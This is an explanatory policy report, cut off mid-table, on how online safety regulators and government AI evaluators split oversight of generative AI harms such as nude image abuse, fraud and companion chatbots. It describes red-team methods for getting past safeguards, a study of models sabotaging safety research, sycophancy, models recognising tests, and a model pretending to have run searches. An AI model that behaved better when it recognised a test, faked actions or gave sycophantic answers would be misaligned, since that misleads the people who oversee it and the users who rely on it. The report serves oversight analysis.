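# Dividing responsibility for generative AI harms between online safety regulators and frontier model evaluators

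## The two kinds of public body and the path from model to harm

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio and video on request. Most people use them for ordinary purposes, but some use them to make sexual images of people who did not consent, or to imitate a relative's voice in a scam. Chatbots can also harm their users, and parents have sued over the deaths of children who used them.

Two kinds of public body now deal with these harms: regulators and frontier model evaluators. The regulators police companies that offer something to the public. Online safety regulators, such as Ofcom in the UK, enforce duties on online services to limit illegal or harmful content. Consumer regulators, such as the US Federal Trade Commission, enforce laws against unfair, deceptive or unsafe trading. Frontier model evaluators ("evaluators") are teams of scientists inside government who test the most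 capable AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that stops a model or service from producing or assisting harm. Evaluators are newer than regulators (the UK founded the first in November 2023), and most have no legal powers.

Which body should act on a harm depends a good deal on where someone could have stopped it, so this section begins with the path from model to victim.

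### One image, three stages

In an invented case of a common type, a man copies a photograph of a colleague from her social media page, uploads it to an image-editing app and asks for a nude version, which the app returns. He posts it in a group chat, somebody there puts it on a public website, and within a week her employer has seen it. This is intimate image abuse, which means making or sharing sexual or nude images of a person, including AI-made ones, without their consent.

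Long before the man opened the app, a developer trained the image model underneath it. The **model stage** covers building and releasing a model. Here the developer decides whether to include nude photographs in the training data, whether to train the model to refuse requests to undress people, and how hard to try to break those refusals before launch. This stage includes pre-release testing, which examines a model before the public can use it. The developer also decides whether to publish the model's parameters, and this choice has the longest consequences. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run or alter it without the developer's involvement, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

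The app belongs to the **service stage**, in which a company offers the model to users as a product. That company may be the model's developer or a small firm that rents access to someone else's model. It decides who can open an account, whether to check users' ages, which requests to filter out, whether to scan finished pictures with a second program, and what to keep in the logs. The developer may not control these things if another company runs the service.

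The **distribution stage** covers spreading a model's output and acting on it. In the colleague's case, it begins when the picture leaves the app, and it includes the group chat, the public website and the search engine that finds the picture. In a fraud, it includes the phone call, the victim who believes the voice and the bank that sends the money.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes the safety of advanced AI as a duty shared across every step from early development to use, particularly between the companies that develop systems and those that deploy them. Some public body still needs to check on each party that shares this duty.

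Not every harm passes through all three stages. If the man had run an open-weight model on his own computer, no service would have been involved, so there would have been no account to suspend, filter to fix or company to write to. Only the developer, before release, and the places where the picture later appeared could have made a difference. Running models locally is getting easier. The UK's evaluator, the AI Security Institute (AISI), pointed out in *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* that companies now compress models until they run on a smartphone, and it expects criminal use to grow along with consumer use. With a companion chatbot, one designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support, the harm happens inside the conversation, so the path ends at the service stage and a social network has nothing to take down. Sometimes a single owner controls every stage. xAI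 trains the Grok models, offers Grok as a chatbot and shares an owner with the social network X, where Grok's pictures circulate.

Governments can also add checkpoints. On 8 September 2026 the UK's culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told the House of Commons that the government would legislate to make major technology companies build protections into children's devices. According to Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), the aim is to prevent children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images on their phones and tablets. Such a safeguard works whether an image came from a camera or a model and does not need the model developer's cooperation, but it does not help the adult colleague.

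### The bodies that police services

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, had supervised broadcasting and telephone companies for two decades before Parliament gave it powers over online services in the Online Safety Act 2023. It can require information from the services it regulates and fine them up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block a service. Ofcom does not settle individual complaints, so it would not take up the colleague's case, but it could use her account as evidence about the website.

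In Australia, by contrast, she could complain to the eSafety Commissioner, which under the Online Safety Act 2021 can order the poster, the website or its host to remove intimate images posted without consent. Of the regulators discussed here, eSafety works most closely with individual victims. It can also require services to report on how they protect users, and can seek civil penalties in court if they fail to comply.

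The European Union divides supervision by size. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, the European Commission supervises platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. National authorities called Digital Services Coordinators supervise most of the rest, each covering the services established in its own country. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Users complain to the coordinator where they live, which may have to pass the complaint to a coordinator in another country.

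The US has no online safety regulator with comparable general duties to enforce. The closest is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which relies on a law more than a century old against unfair or deceptive business practices. It can order companies to answer detailed questions even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. But it can generally seek civil penalties only for breaches of particular statutes, rules or earlier orders, not for a company's first unfair or deceptive act. Like Ofcom, it receives many reports from consumers and uses them to find patterns rather than resolving each one.

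All these bodies can act only where there is a service and their statute covers it. Whether a given chatbot is covered is a legal question, and the answer varies by country.

### The bodies that test models

The UK institute is the best-resourced evaluator to publish its figures. AISI puts its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100, and it has priority access to publicly funded computing power worth over £1.5 billion. It tests leading models before and after release, but it cannot require developers to take part. Ministers wrote in 2023 that the institute "is not a regulator", that it would receive information on a voluntary basis, that it would not be responsible for decisions to release a model, and that it would never certify a system as safe. If it finds a serious weakness a week before launch, the developer may fix it, delay the launch, or launch anyway.

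Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a similar basis. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let CAISI examine models before public release. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provided versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the models could do without them. The agreements concern national security and aim at "voluntary product improvements". Although xAI is a signatory, the announcement does not mention sexual images, children or fraud.

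The White House kept to the voluntary approach in August, when it completed a framework for testing models' ability to hack, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Rogue AI agents had broken into companies only weeks earlier. If those break-ins did not lead to a compulsory test for hacking, a compulsory test for image abuse looks some way off.

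A body that rests on agreements and ministerial direction can also change quickly. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). By October news agencies were calling the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. In November an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, *AP sources* (2026), reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's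 officials to report informally to one of its offices. More important for regulators, the AP's summary in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) says that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Ofcom and the FTC cannot learn from test results that the government keeps to itself.

Australia joined late, announcing an AI Safety Institute in November 2025. The institute was to be part of the industry department, where it would test models and advise other parts of government. The government announced no powers of compulsion for it.

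The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the exception because it both evaluates models and enforces the law on them, the EU's AI Act of 2024. Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, compared its functions with those of the UK institute. Both develop tests and watch for unforeseen risks, but only the AI Office supervises the application of rules and investigates possible infringements. The Act lets the Commission demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. As adopted, the Act allowed the Commission to use these powers and impose fines from 2 August 2026.

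However, a parliament can grant legal powers faster than an office can hire people able to use them. When Thurnherr and colleagues wrote in March 2025, the UK institute had evaluated 16 models, while the AI Office had carried out no technical evaluation and was still looking for a lead scientific adviser. The office had spent its first year on a code of practice, which it drafted with more than 1,000 stakeholders. This comparison is now 21 months old, and the office has had time to catch up.

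The formal powers of all these bodies, by the law or arrangement each one works from, compare as follows.

| Body | Works from | Demand information? | See a model before release? | Fine? | Block a service? | Hear complaints? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (UK) | Online Safety Act 2023 | Yes | No | Yes, up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue | Yes, through a court | Accepts reports; does not settle individual cases |
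| eSafety (Australia) | Online Safety Act 2021 | Yes | No | Yes, chiefly through a court | In narrow cases | Yes, and can order removal |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act 2022 | Yes, from the largest platforms | No | Yes, up to 6% of turnover | Last resort, through national authorities and courts | Users go to national coordinators |
| National coordinators (EU) | Digital Services Act 2022 | Yes | No | Yes, up to 6% of turnover | Last resort, through a court | Yes |
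| Federal Trade Commission (US) | Federal Trade Commission Act 1914, as amended | Yes | No | For breaches of certain laws, rules and orders | No; can ask a court to stop a practice | Accepts reports; does not settle individual cases |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Ministerial decision | No | Yes, if the developer agrees | No | No | No |
| CAISI, now CAISSI (US) | Agreements with developers | No | Yes, if the developer agrees | No | No | No |
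| AI Office (EU) | AI Act 2024 | Yes, from model developers | No general right; can demand access to evaluate | Yes, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Can have a model restricted or withdrawn | From companies that build on a model |
| AI Safety Institute (Australia) | Ministerial decision, November 2025 | No | Only by agreement | No | No | No |

The fourth and fifth columns hardly overlap. Bodies that can fine a company generally see its model only after customers have it, while the evaluators that see unreleased models cannot delay or block their release. The AI Office comes closest to combining the power to fine with early access, but it has no general right to inspect a model before launch.

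Developers voluntarily give evaluators things that a regulator might have to fight for, including models stripped of their safeguards and, in AISI's description of its own position, "privileged access to their development approaches". They plausibly do so because evaluators cannot fine them. If the UK institute had the power to punish developers, their lawyers would start vetting their emails to it. But voluntary access covers only developers willing to grant it, and the agreements are with large, well-known laboratories. The maker of the app in the invented case has probably never heard of any evaluator and has no reason to invite one in.

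### What the UK institute is for

The UK institute's remit has moved twice in three years, once in substance and once on the government's organisation chart.

The institute's remit was broad when it was founded. In November 2023 ministers published a paper setting out four priorities for testing. Three were abilities useful to criminals and hostile states, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control over AI systems. The fourth, societal impacts, covered psychological effects on users, privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs, effects on democracy and systemic discrimination. The paper's introduction cited chatbots that had encouraged harmful actions. Ministers expected some of the work on societal impacts to happen after release, using data on how people used the models and reports of things going wrong. They also suggested that the institute might help set up a process for the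 public to report harms from AI systems. As written, this remit reached well into the service stage, and a reader in 2023 could reasonably have expected the institute to take an interest in a teenager's conversations with a companion chatbot.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the new name would reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications. These were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes "such as fraud and child sexual abuse". The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It would gain a criminal misuse team, working jointly with the Home Office, the department responsible for policing. The team would study, among other subjects, the use of AI to make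 child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which includes both photographed and generated images.

Ten days later, Kyle denied that anything had really changed. In a written statement published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said that the new name better described priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that his department handled bias through other programmes. On bias, this is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, which lists biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to test. He has a better case on psychological effects and manipulation. The institute's later plan of work, AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, names six areas of risk, including "human influence", which covers AI that manipulates or deceives people, and "societal resilience", which covers the effects of wide deployment. So part of the original breadth survived under new labels. Critics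 have objected to the narrower remit, and some want it widened again.

With the renaming, the institute gained a dedicated team and a partnership with the Home Office for two of the three harms at issue here, fraud and CSAM. The 2023 paper had offered neither. Kyle's two announcements do not mention the third harm, sexual images of adults. The words "such as" leave room for it, and the criminal misuse team is concerned about realistic generated images in general, but the institute's job does not explicitly include the invented case of the colleague.

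The criminal misuse team works mainly at the model stage. It works with the Home Office, police and security officials to map how a criminal might use a model, then checks whether models comply with criminal requests and tells developers where the refusals fail. The research agenda acknowledged that these tests had so far used only text, which is a large limitation for anyone concerned with images or cloned voices. It listed tests of image, audio and video generation as future work, and described CSAM as an emerging area that the institute was still exploring.

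In its account of the team's methods, AISI also said it intended to test "derivative" consumer apps, such as those for editing and generating content. The app that undressed the colleague fits that description. Testing such apps takes an evaluator beyond the model to the service stage, where Ofcom already has duties to enforce. Two bodies can examine the same app without harm, provided each knows what the other has found.

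### Two departments where there was one

Until the summer of 2026, a single UK department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), housed the institute and held ministerial responsibility for online safety, including policy on the Act that Ofcom enforces. Andy Burnham abolished DSIT after becoming prime minister. The change dates from 21 July 2026, when the leader of the House of Lords announced it in a written statement on his behalf (Markson, 2026, *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*).

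The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Responsibility for online safety moved to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). Ofcom is an independent regulator, so it did not move, but it now deals with different ministers.

The government gave a fuller reason for moving online safety than for moving the institute. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the fact sheet published the next day, argues that the old boundaries between print, broadcasting and social media have dissolved, so one department should oversee telecoms, media and online safety alongside its existing work on young people. On the institute, it says only that the Cabinet Office would take charge of AI strategy and of getting civil servants to use AI, and that the institute would move with those responsibilities "to deliver this step change".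 It doesn't explain why a body that tests models for dangerous abilities belongs beside a programme to spread their use. Proximity to the prime minister and to national security officials would be an obvious reason, but the government did not give it.

Specialists in online harm had reasons to welcome the half of the change that concerned them. In *Burnham’s Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, a commentary for the London defence and security think tank RUSI, Sophie Williams-Dunning, Andy Pryce and Jamie MacColl argue that DSIT had a conflict of purpose. It courted investment from the large technology companies while it was supposed to confront them over harm on their services, and it often put investment first. They also describe the Online Safety Act as stranded, because DCMS had developed it, DSIT took over its enforcement in 2023, and confusion followed about which minister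 was responsible. They call enforcement slow at best. Their subject is disinformation, and they grant that the Act's scope and the difficulty of enforcing it matter as much as the confusion over responsibility. They report that others thought the whole reorganisation would waste time.

The institute now shares a department with officials whose task is to bring AI into every part of the civil service, and it relies on the goodwill of the companies that sell AI. This may turn out not to matter, but if a conflict between promotion and policing was a good reason to take online safety out of DSIT, somebody should have asked whether the institute was moving into a similar one.

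As a result, the two kinds of body now fall under different departments. Why a chatbot's safeguards failed is partly a question for the Cabinet Office and partly one for DCMS. The Home Office works with both departments' sides. It is the institute's partner on criminal misuse, and its officials worked with Nandy's on the talks with Apple and Google that preceded her September announcement. It is probably the department best placed to notice when the institute and Ofcom are looking at the same problem.

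Government web pages differ on which department the institute belongs to, depending on when they were updated. AISI's *AI Security Institute* page on the main government website places it in the Cabinet Office. On AISI's own website, the page that presented its test results on 1 December 2026 still had a footer assigning it to DSIT, four months after the prime minister abolished that department.

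### Where the testing effort goes

Those December results are a good example of an evaluator's most demanding work. AISI had built a cyber range called Zero Energy, a simulated company network for practising attacks, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The institute consulted the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security, while building its recent ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. No model had completed The Last Ones, the institute's simulation of an attack on a small and weakly defended network, until April.

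This is impressive work that no online safety regulator could have done, but it answers a different question from the one a regulator would ask about an image app. The testers switched off the models' cyber safeguards to find out the most the models could do. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns in its abstract that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use. With intimate image abuse, hardly anyone doubts that image models can produce a convincing nude, as they have been able to for years. A regulator needs to know whether the safeguards hold in everyday use of the public product, against a user with no special skill.

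The institute's other work is more varied. In late April and early May 2026, AISI published a cyber evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, and a study of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. It also announced a partnership with Microsoft that included testing safeguards. Another paper from those weeks, under the heading of human influence, found that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic a model is, meaning how readily it tells people what they want to hear. Of these, the sycophancy paper is the most relevant to the danger that a companion chatbot poses to a lonely fourteen-year-old. But it is about the language model, while the fourteen-year-old is talking to a product with a persona, a memory and a business model that someone chose at the service stage.

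## What model tests and service investigations can each show

Evaluators mostly run experiments. Online safety regulators mostly build cases, which have to establish what a company did about a risk with evidence that will stand up when the company disputes it. The methods have started to overlap, because Ofcom now tries out chatbots itself.

### An evaluator's test

Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether criminals could use a chatbot to write messages that seem to come from a victim's bank. It first needs to define a requirement that the model can pass or fail. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends starting from the developer's usage policy, so that a rule against using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. The requirement should also specify the kinds of attackers it covers.

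The attacker a test assumes matters a good deal. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), three of whose six authors worked at AISI, sets out a full test for an imaginary developer. Its attacker has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. That profile fits somebody planning a weapon. A scammer would more likely give up after an afternoon and try another chatbot, so a test for fraud should probably assume less patient attackers, and many more of them.

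Experts on the threat then write a set of harmful requests that covers the main routes to the harm. For the bank scam, these might include requests for the opening text message, replies to a suspicious victim and a script for the follow-up call. Some tests need little more than a fixed list of questions and a way to mark the answers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of a virology test with 322 questions written by PhD-level virologists. Such a test is broad and easy to repeat, but it doesn't show whether a criminal could get an answer by rewording a refused request.

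Clymer and colleagues therefore use a red team, whose members try to get the requests answered despite the safeguards. They may send the model anything they like, in any order. Repeated account bans would leave them little time for testing, so the organisers don't ban them. Instead, they tell testers when a real service would have banned them and add time to their scores. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks meant to stop banned users from returning. The result is a curve for each tester, showing how many requests they got answered against the time they spent.

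Someone must also grade the answers. Clymer and colleagues use a scale from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the same model would give without safeguards. Only a tester with access to the model without safeguards can apply this scale. Graders also make mistakes, and their mistakes matter more when failures are rare. If a grader wrongly marks one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, a model that really fails once in 1,000 attempts will appear to fail twice.

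Scores from different tests are hard to compare. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that defeat the safeguards. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons of these rates often do not support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer. For example, one evaluator might count every attempt separately, while another allows 50 attempts at each request and records a success if any of them works. If failures are rare, the second method could give a rate nearly 50 times higher for the same model.

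Finally, the evaluator has to work out how much the model added, since criminals wrote fake bank messages long before chatbots existed. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) says that red-team reports rarely measure what motivated people could do with ordinary tools such as web search. A trial can supply that comparison. In March 2026, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley gave one group of novices several leading models, restricted a similar group to internet search, and compared the two groups on biosecurity tasks. Clymer and colleagues instead calculate the difference from estimates of the risk without the assistant and the risk with an assistant that has no safeguards. They then use the red team's results to calculate how much the safeguards reduce the risk.

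Uplift, which measures how much a model adds to what people can already do, makes sense for weapons that few people could build unaided, but it works badly for intimate image abuse. Many apps already make nude images from photographs of clothed people, so another one adds little to what an abuser can do, yet every image it produces still harms the person shown.

### A regulator's investigation

Ofcom can begin with the company's written risk assessment. The Online Safety Act requires the services it covers to assess the risk that their users will encounter illegal content. When Ofcom opened its investigation into X over sexual images made with Grok, its launch statement of 12 January 2026 included the duty to update that assessment before making any significant change to a service. Ofcom can learn from the assessment what the company knew and when, but not whether the safeguards work.

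Ofcom can send a company questions that it must by law answer accurately, completely and on time. According to Ofcom's update of 3 February 2026, it sent the first requests to X in the week after the investigation opened, and more followed. In principle, these requests can obtain evidence that no outside tester could get, such as how many people asked for undressed pictures, how many of those requests the filters blocked, and what the company's own tests found before launch.

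Meta, X and TikTok challenged Ofcom's requests for data on their content moderation and lost because they failed to show that the burden was disproportionate, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. Fines for ignoring a request can be small. Ofcom announced on 4 September 2026 that it had fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and a further £30,000 for failing to respond to a request. A company with something worse to hide might rather pay £30,000 than respond, although the law allows far larger fines.

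Unlike laboratory tests, complaints and press reports give Ofcom evidence that the harm has already reached people. Reports about Grok led Ofcom to contact X on 5 January 2026, a week before it opened its investigation. But the number of complaints is a poor measure of how common the harm is. The colleague in the invented case might never learn that the picture exists, while a single scandal can bring in thousands of reports about the same few images.

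Ofcom's staff can also open accounts and use a service as a customer would. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023), a running list of its research last updated in August 2026, includes a plan to study fraudulent advertising this way. Researchers would follow the steps for placing an advert and sometimes publish a harmless one to test the reporting tools. Ofcom said in a separate notice on 22 June 2026 that it would test chatbots including ChatGPT, Grok, Snapchat's My AI and Talkie, using fictional teenage and adult users, and publish the findings shortly after the end of the year.

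If the evidence gives Ofcom reasonable grounds to believe that a company has broken the law, Ofcom issues a provisional decision and considers the company's reply before making a final decision. The process typically takes months.

### Ofcom's audit of X and Grok

The investigation into X led Ofcom to test a deployed AI model itself. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* dates the public notice of the audit to 17 February 2026. In February and March, Ofcom's researchers were to use X, and Grok on X, through Ofcom-managed accounts and devices. They would record how the functions behaved and minimise contact with other users.

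An audit like this examines the product customers get, including the filters and instructions the company uses with the model at the time. Ofcom can also use it to check the company's written answers.

On 15 January X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. The researchers ran their audit in February and March, so it could show whether those measures held but not how Grok had behaved in early January, when the reports that prompted the investigation appeared. For that earlier period, Ofcom needs X's records and the images people saved. The audit also left out the standalone Grok app, because Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there, and UK law restricts what even a tester may ask an image model to produce.

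Ofcom has not published the audit's results, the prompts or the number of accounts. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, does report one fault of a kind that test accounts are well suited to finding. Under specific conditions, accounts that X had not verified as belonging to adults could open pornography behind its age gate. X fixed this after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom did not say whether the audit or X's own information had revealed the fault, and it said the problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

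Ofcom began another behavioural audit in August 2026, covering Instagram, Facebook, X and Telegram, according to its notice of 11 August. If these audits become routine, the number of attempts will deserve more attention than Ofcom has given it in its notices, because a researcher who tries five requests and one who tries 5,000 can reach opposite conclusions about the same safeguard.

### One failure in 1,000

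The following example is illustrative and does not describe any real product. Suppose that an image app's safeguard fails once in every 1,000 attempts to make a sexual picture of a real person. Suppose also that the attempts are independent, so that one result has no effect on the next. The safeguard holds with probability 0.999 on a single attempt, and with probability 0.999^50 on 50 attempts in a row. A user who tries 50 times therefore gets at least one picture with probability

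1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 0.049, or about 4.9%.

If the app receives two million such attempts a day, it will produce an average of 2,000,000 × 0.001 = 2,000 harmful pictures a day.

An evaluator can calculate the 4.9% without knowing anything about the app's customers, by estimating the safeguard's failure rate and assuming how many times a user might try. But estimating a rate this low takes many attempts. If the evaluator makes 1,000, there is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that the safeguard never fails and so looks perfect. The evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts without a safeguard failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is no worse than one in 1,000.

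Testing cannot produce the figure of 2,000 pictures a day, because that depends on how many people use the app and what they ask for. With 20,000 attempts a day instead of two million, the same safeguard would have the same test score but let through only 20 pictures. A regulator with the right powers can demand the usage data, which only the company holds, while most evaluators can only ask for it. Even the company may struggle to count these pictures accurately, because its logs are least likely to flag the attempts that got past its filters.

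The logs would also show how the attempts divide among users, which affects how many people end up with a picture:

| Users per day | Attempts each | Chance that a user succeeds at least once | Users who succeed | Pictures produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 40,000 | 50 | 4.9% | about 1,950 | 2,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 63% | about 1,260 | 2,000 |

The remedy depends on which row is closest to the truth. Suspending people after 20 refused requests would stop nearly everyone in the bottom row and nobody in the top one.

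Real attempts are rarely independent or equally promising. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each query its own probability of drawing out the bad behaviour. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

When every p is 0.001 and n is 50, this gives the 4.9% again. But much of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities. In an extreme case, one wording in 1,000 always works and the rest never do, so the average failure rate is still one in 1,000. A user who picks a wording at random and sends it 50 times has a 0.1% chance of success, but anyone who finds the working version on a forum succeeds at once. Once that version spreads, the estimate of 2,000 pictures a day would be far too low.

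Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, wanted to forecast such rare failures from small tests. They note that a typical test uses hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a test to the riskiest ones in a much larger set. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Forecasts with this accuracy can help a developer decide whether to worry, but they are too imprecise for counting victims.

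Their test queries and "deployment" queries also came from the same source, whereas real customers ask things that no tester thought of. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) made forecasts for toxic prompts from real chats, scoring each prompt by the probability that the model's response would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the highest score in deployment exceeded the forecast.

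A developer is better placed to predict how a model will behave after release, because it has both the model and the customers' conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write one instead (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). They counted the bad replies to forecast how often the new model would give them, then checked the forecasts after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

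This is good by the standards of the field, but for GPT-5.4 the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous model. They did better where behaviour had changed substantially. The worst forecast was of how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

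They also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, to test how well it would work for an outsider. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. So an evaluator without access to company logs can still learn something about how often a model misbehaves, but not the number of attempts. The study is less helpful on image abuse because it excluded conversations with file attachments, which presumably include uploaded photographs.

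### Testing a model and testing a product

Evaluators and academics often test a model through its API, which other companies' software uses to send it requests. The public mostly uses an app or a website, where the company may add hidden instructions, filters, web search and a memory of past conversations. Any of these can change the model's answers.

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts, within seconds of each other, to the API and the chat website of seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems, and repeated each prompt five times. The prompts came from nine benchmarks, most of which test general ability, while the others test social bias, sycophancy and factual reliability. The API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average and gave more consistent answers.

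Some individual gaps were much larger than the 3.4-point average. In the sycophancy test, the model reads a person's account of a dispute and a second version with the moral roles reversed. It counts as sycophantic if it sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse on the website than through the API, so testing only the API would have greatly understated the chatbot's sycophancy. The ranking of the systems could also change. GPT 5.4 Thinking did better than GPT 5.3 Instant on social bias through the API but worse on the website.

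Wang and colleagues tried to make API tests of five systems match their websites by adding versions of the hidden instructions that had circulated publicly. The average gap in accuracy, counting differences in either direction, barely changed, going from 6.5 points to 6.4. They could not confirm that the API and the website ran exactly the same version of each model, so part of the gap may come from the models themselves. This hardly matters to a regulator, since the public uses the website either way.

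The OpenAI forecasts support the same conclusion. Williams and colleagues traced their largest errors mainly to differences between their test set-up and the live product, rather than to changes in what users asked. They estimate that if the set-up had matched the product perfectly, their worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Even with the developer's own model and data, a mismatch in the surrounding software made some of their forecasts inaccurate.

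Neither study covers companion chatbots or sexual images made from photographs. Wang and colleagues switched off memory and personalisation to make the comparison fair, so the gap they found does not reflect some of the features that matter most in a companion chatbot. A persona, a memory of what the user has confided, or filters relaxed for users assumed to be adults could make the product more dangerous than the underlying model. An image app could also be safer than the model it runs on if it scans every finished picture.

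The design in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) is probably more useful for a regulator. It compares the ChatGPT website with the API, with web search on and off, without equalising them, because the aim is to audit each as deployed.

Testing products has its own drawbacks. It is slow, and the results go out of date. Wang and colleagues sent no more than 150 queries every three hours, partly to avoid triggering the companies' bot defences. At that pace, the 3,000 attempts in the illustrative example would take 60 hours. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots that reinforce users' delusions, warns that companies make many updates without announcing them, so a model with the same name may behave differently a few months later.

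A live product used in an ordinary way gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own conversations into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Ofcom's researchers can reduce this problem by writing like customers, which is harder for an evaluator working through a long list of expert questions.

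### A weakness shared by many products

A regulator that investigates one company at a time can miss a fault in the underlying model. Continuing the example, suppose the two million daily attempts go to twenty apps that all rent the same image model, with 100,000 attempts each. Each app lets through about 100 pictures a day. A regulator that investigates one app may persuade it to add a better filter that stops all 100. The other nineteen still let through about 1,900 a day, and more if the first app's users move to them.

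An evaluator that tested the underlying model could find the weakness once, and the developer could repair it for all twenty apps. With an open-weight model, the repair might not reach every app, because each app might run its own copy and never update it.

This argument rests on how companies build their products, and there is little direct evidence of how often the pattern occurs. A regulator could look for it by asking every company it investigates which model its product uses. Ofcom has also planned a study closer to an evaluator's test, in which its researchers would query a range of search and generative AI services through their APIs in summer 2026 to see which responded with material harmful to children. Because the study is for a report required by the Online Safety Act rather than a case against one company, it could reveal weaknesses common to several models. Ofcom would then have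 to check the apps built on those models, since a filter may hide a weakness in one app while a persona makes it worse in another.

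## Which laws reach chatbots and the models behind them

The UK Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, nearly a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but wrote it mainly for social networks and search engines, and some chatbots fall outside it. Laws in the EU, the US and Australia cover different services, so a chatbot outside the UK Act can still be regulated in Australia.

In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model and offers it to the public as a general chatbot through a website. The chatbot writes only text, talks to one user at a time and answers from what the model learned in training, without looking anything up. People use it for recipes and job applications, and a fourteen-year-old uses it to talk about how lonely she is.

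### The UK's three tests

Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act can cover a chatbot in three ways. A chatbot that lets users share content with each other is a user-to-user service, and one that searches more than one website or database is a search service. The Act also covers chatbots that publish pornography. The invented chatbot does none of these things, so Ofcom has no power over it, whatever it tells the fourteen-year-old.

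Small changes to the product change which laws apply to it. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) describes the features that matter, which would affect the invented chatbot as follows.

| Version of the chatbot | Position under the Online Safety Act |
|---|---|
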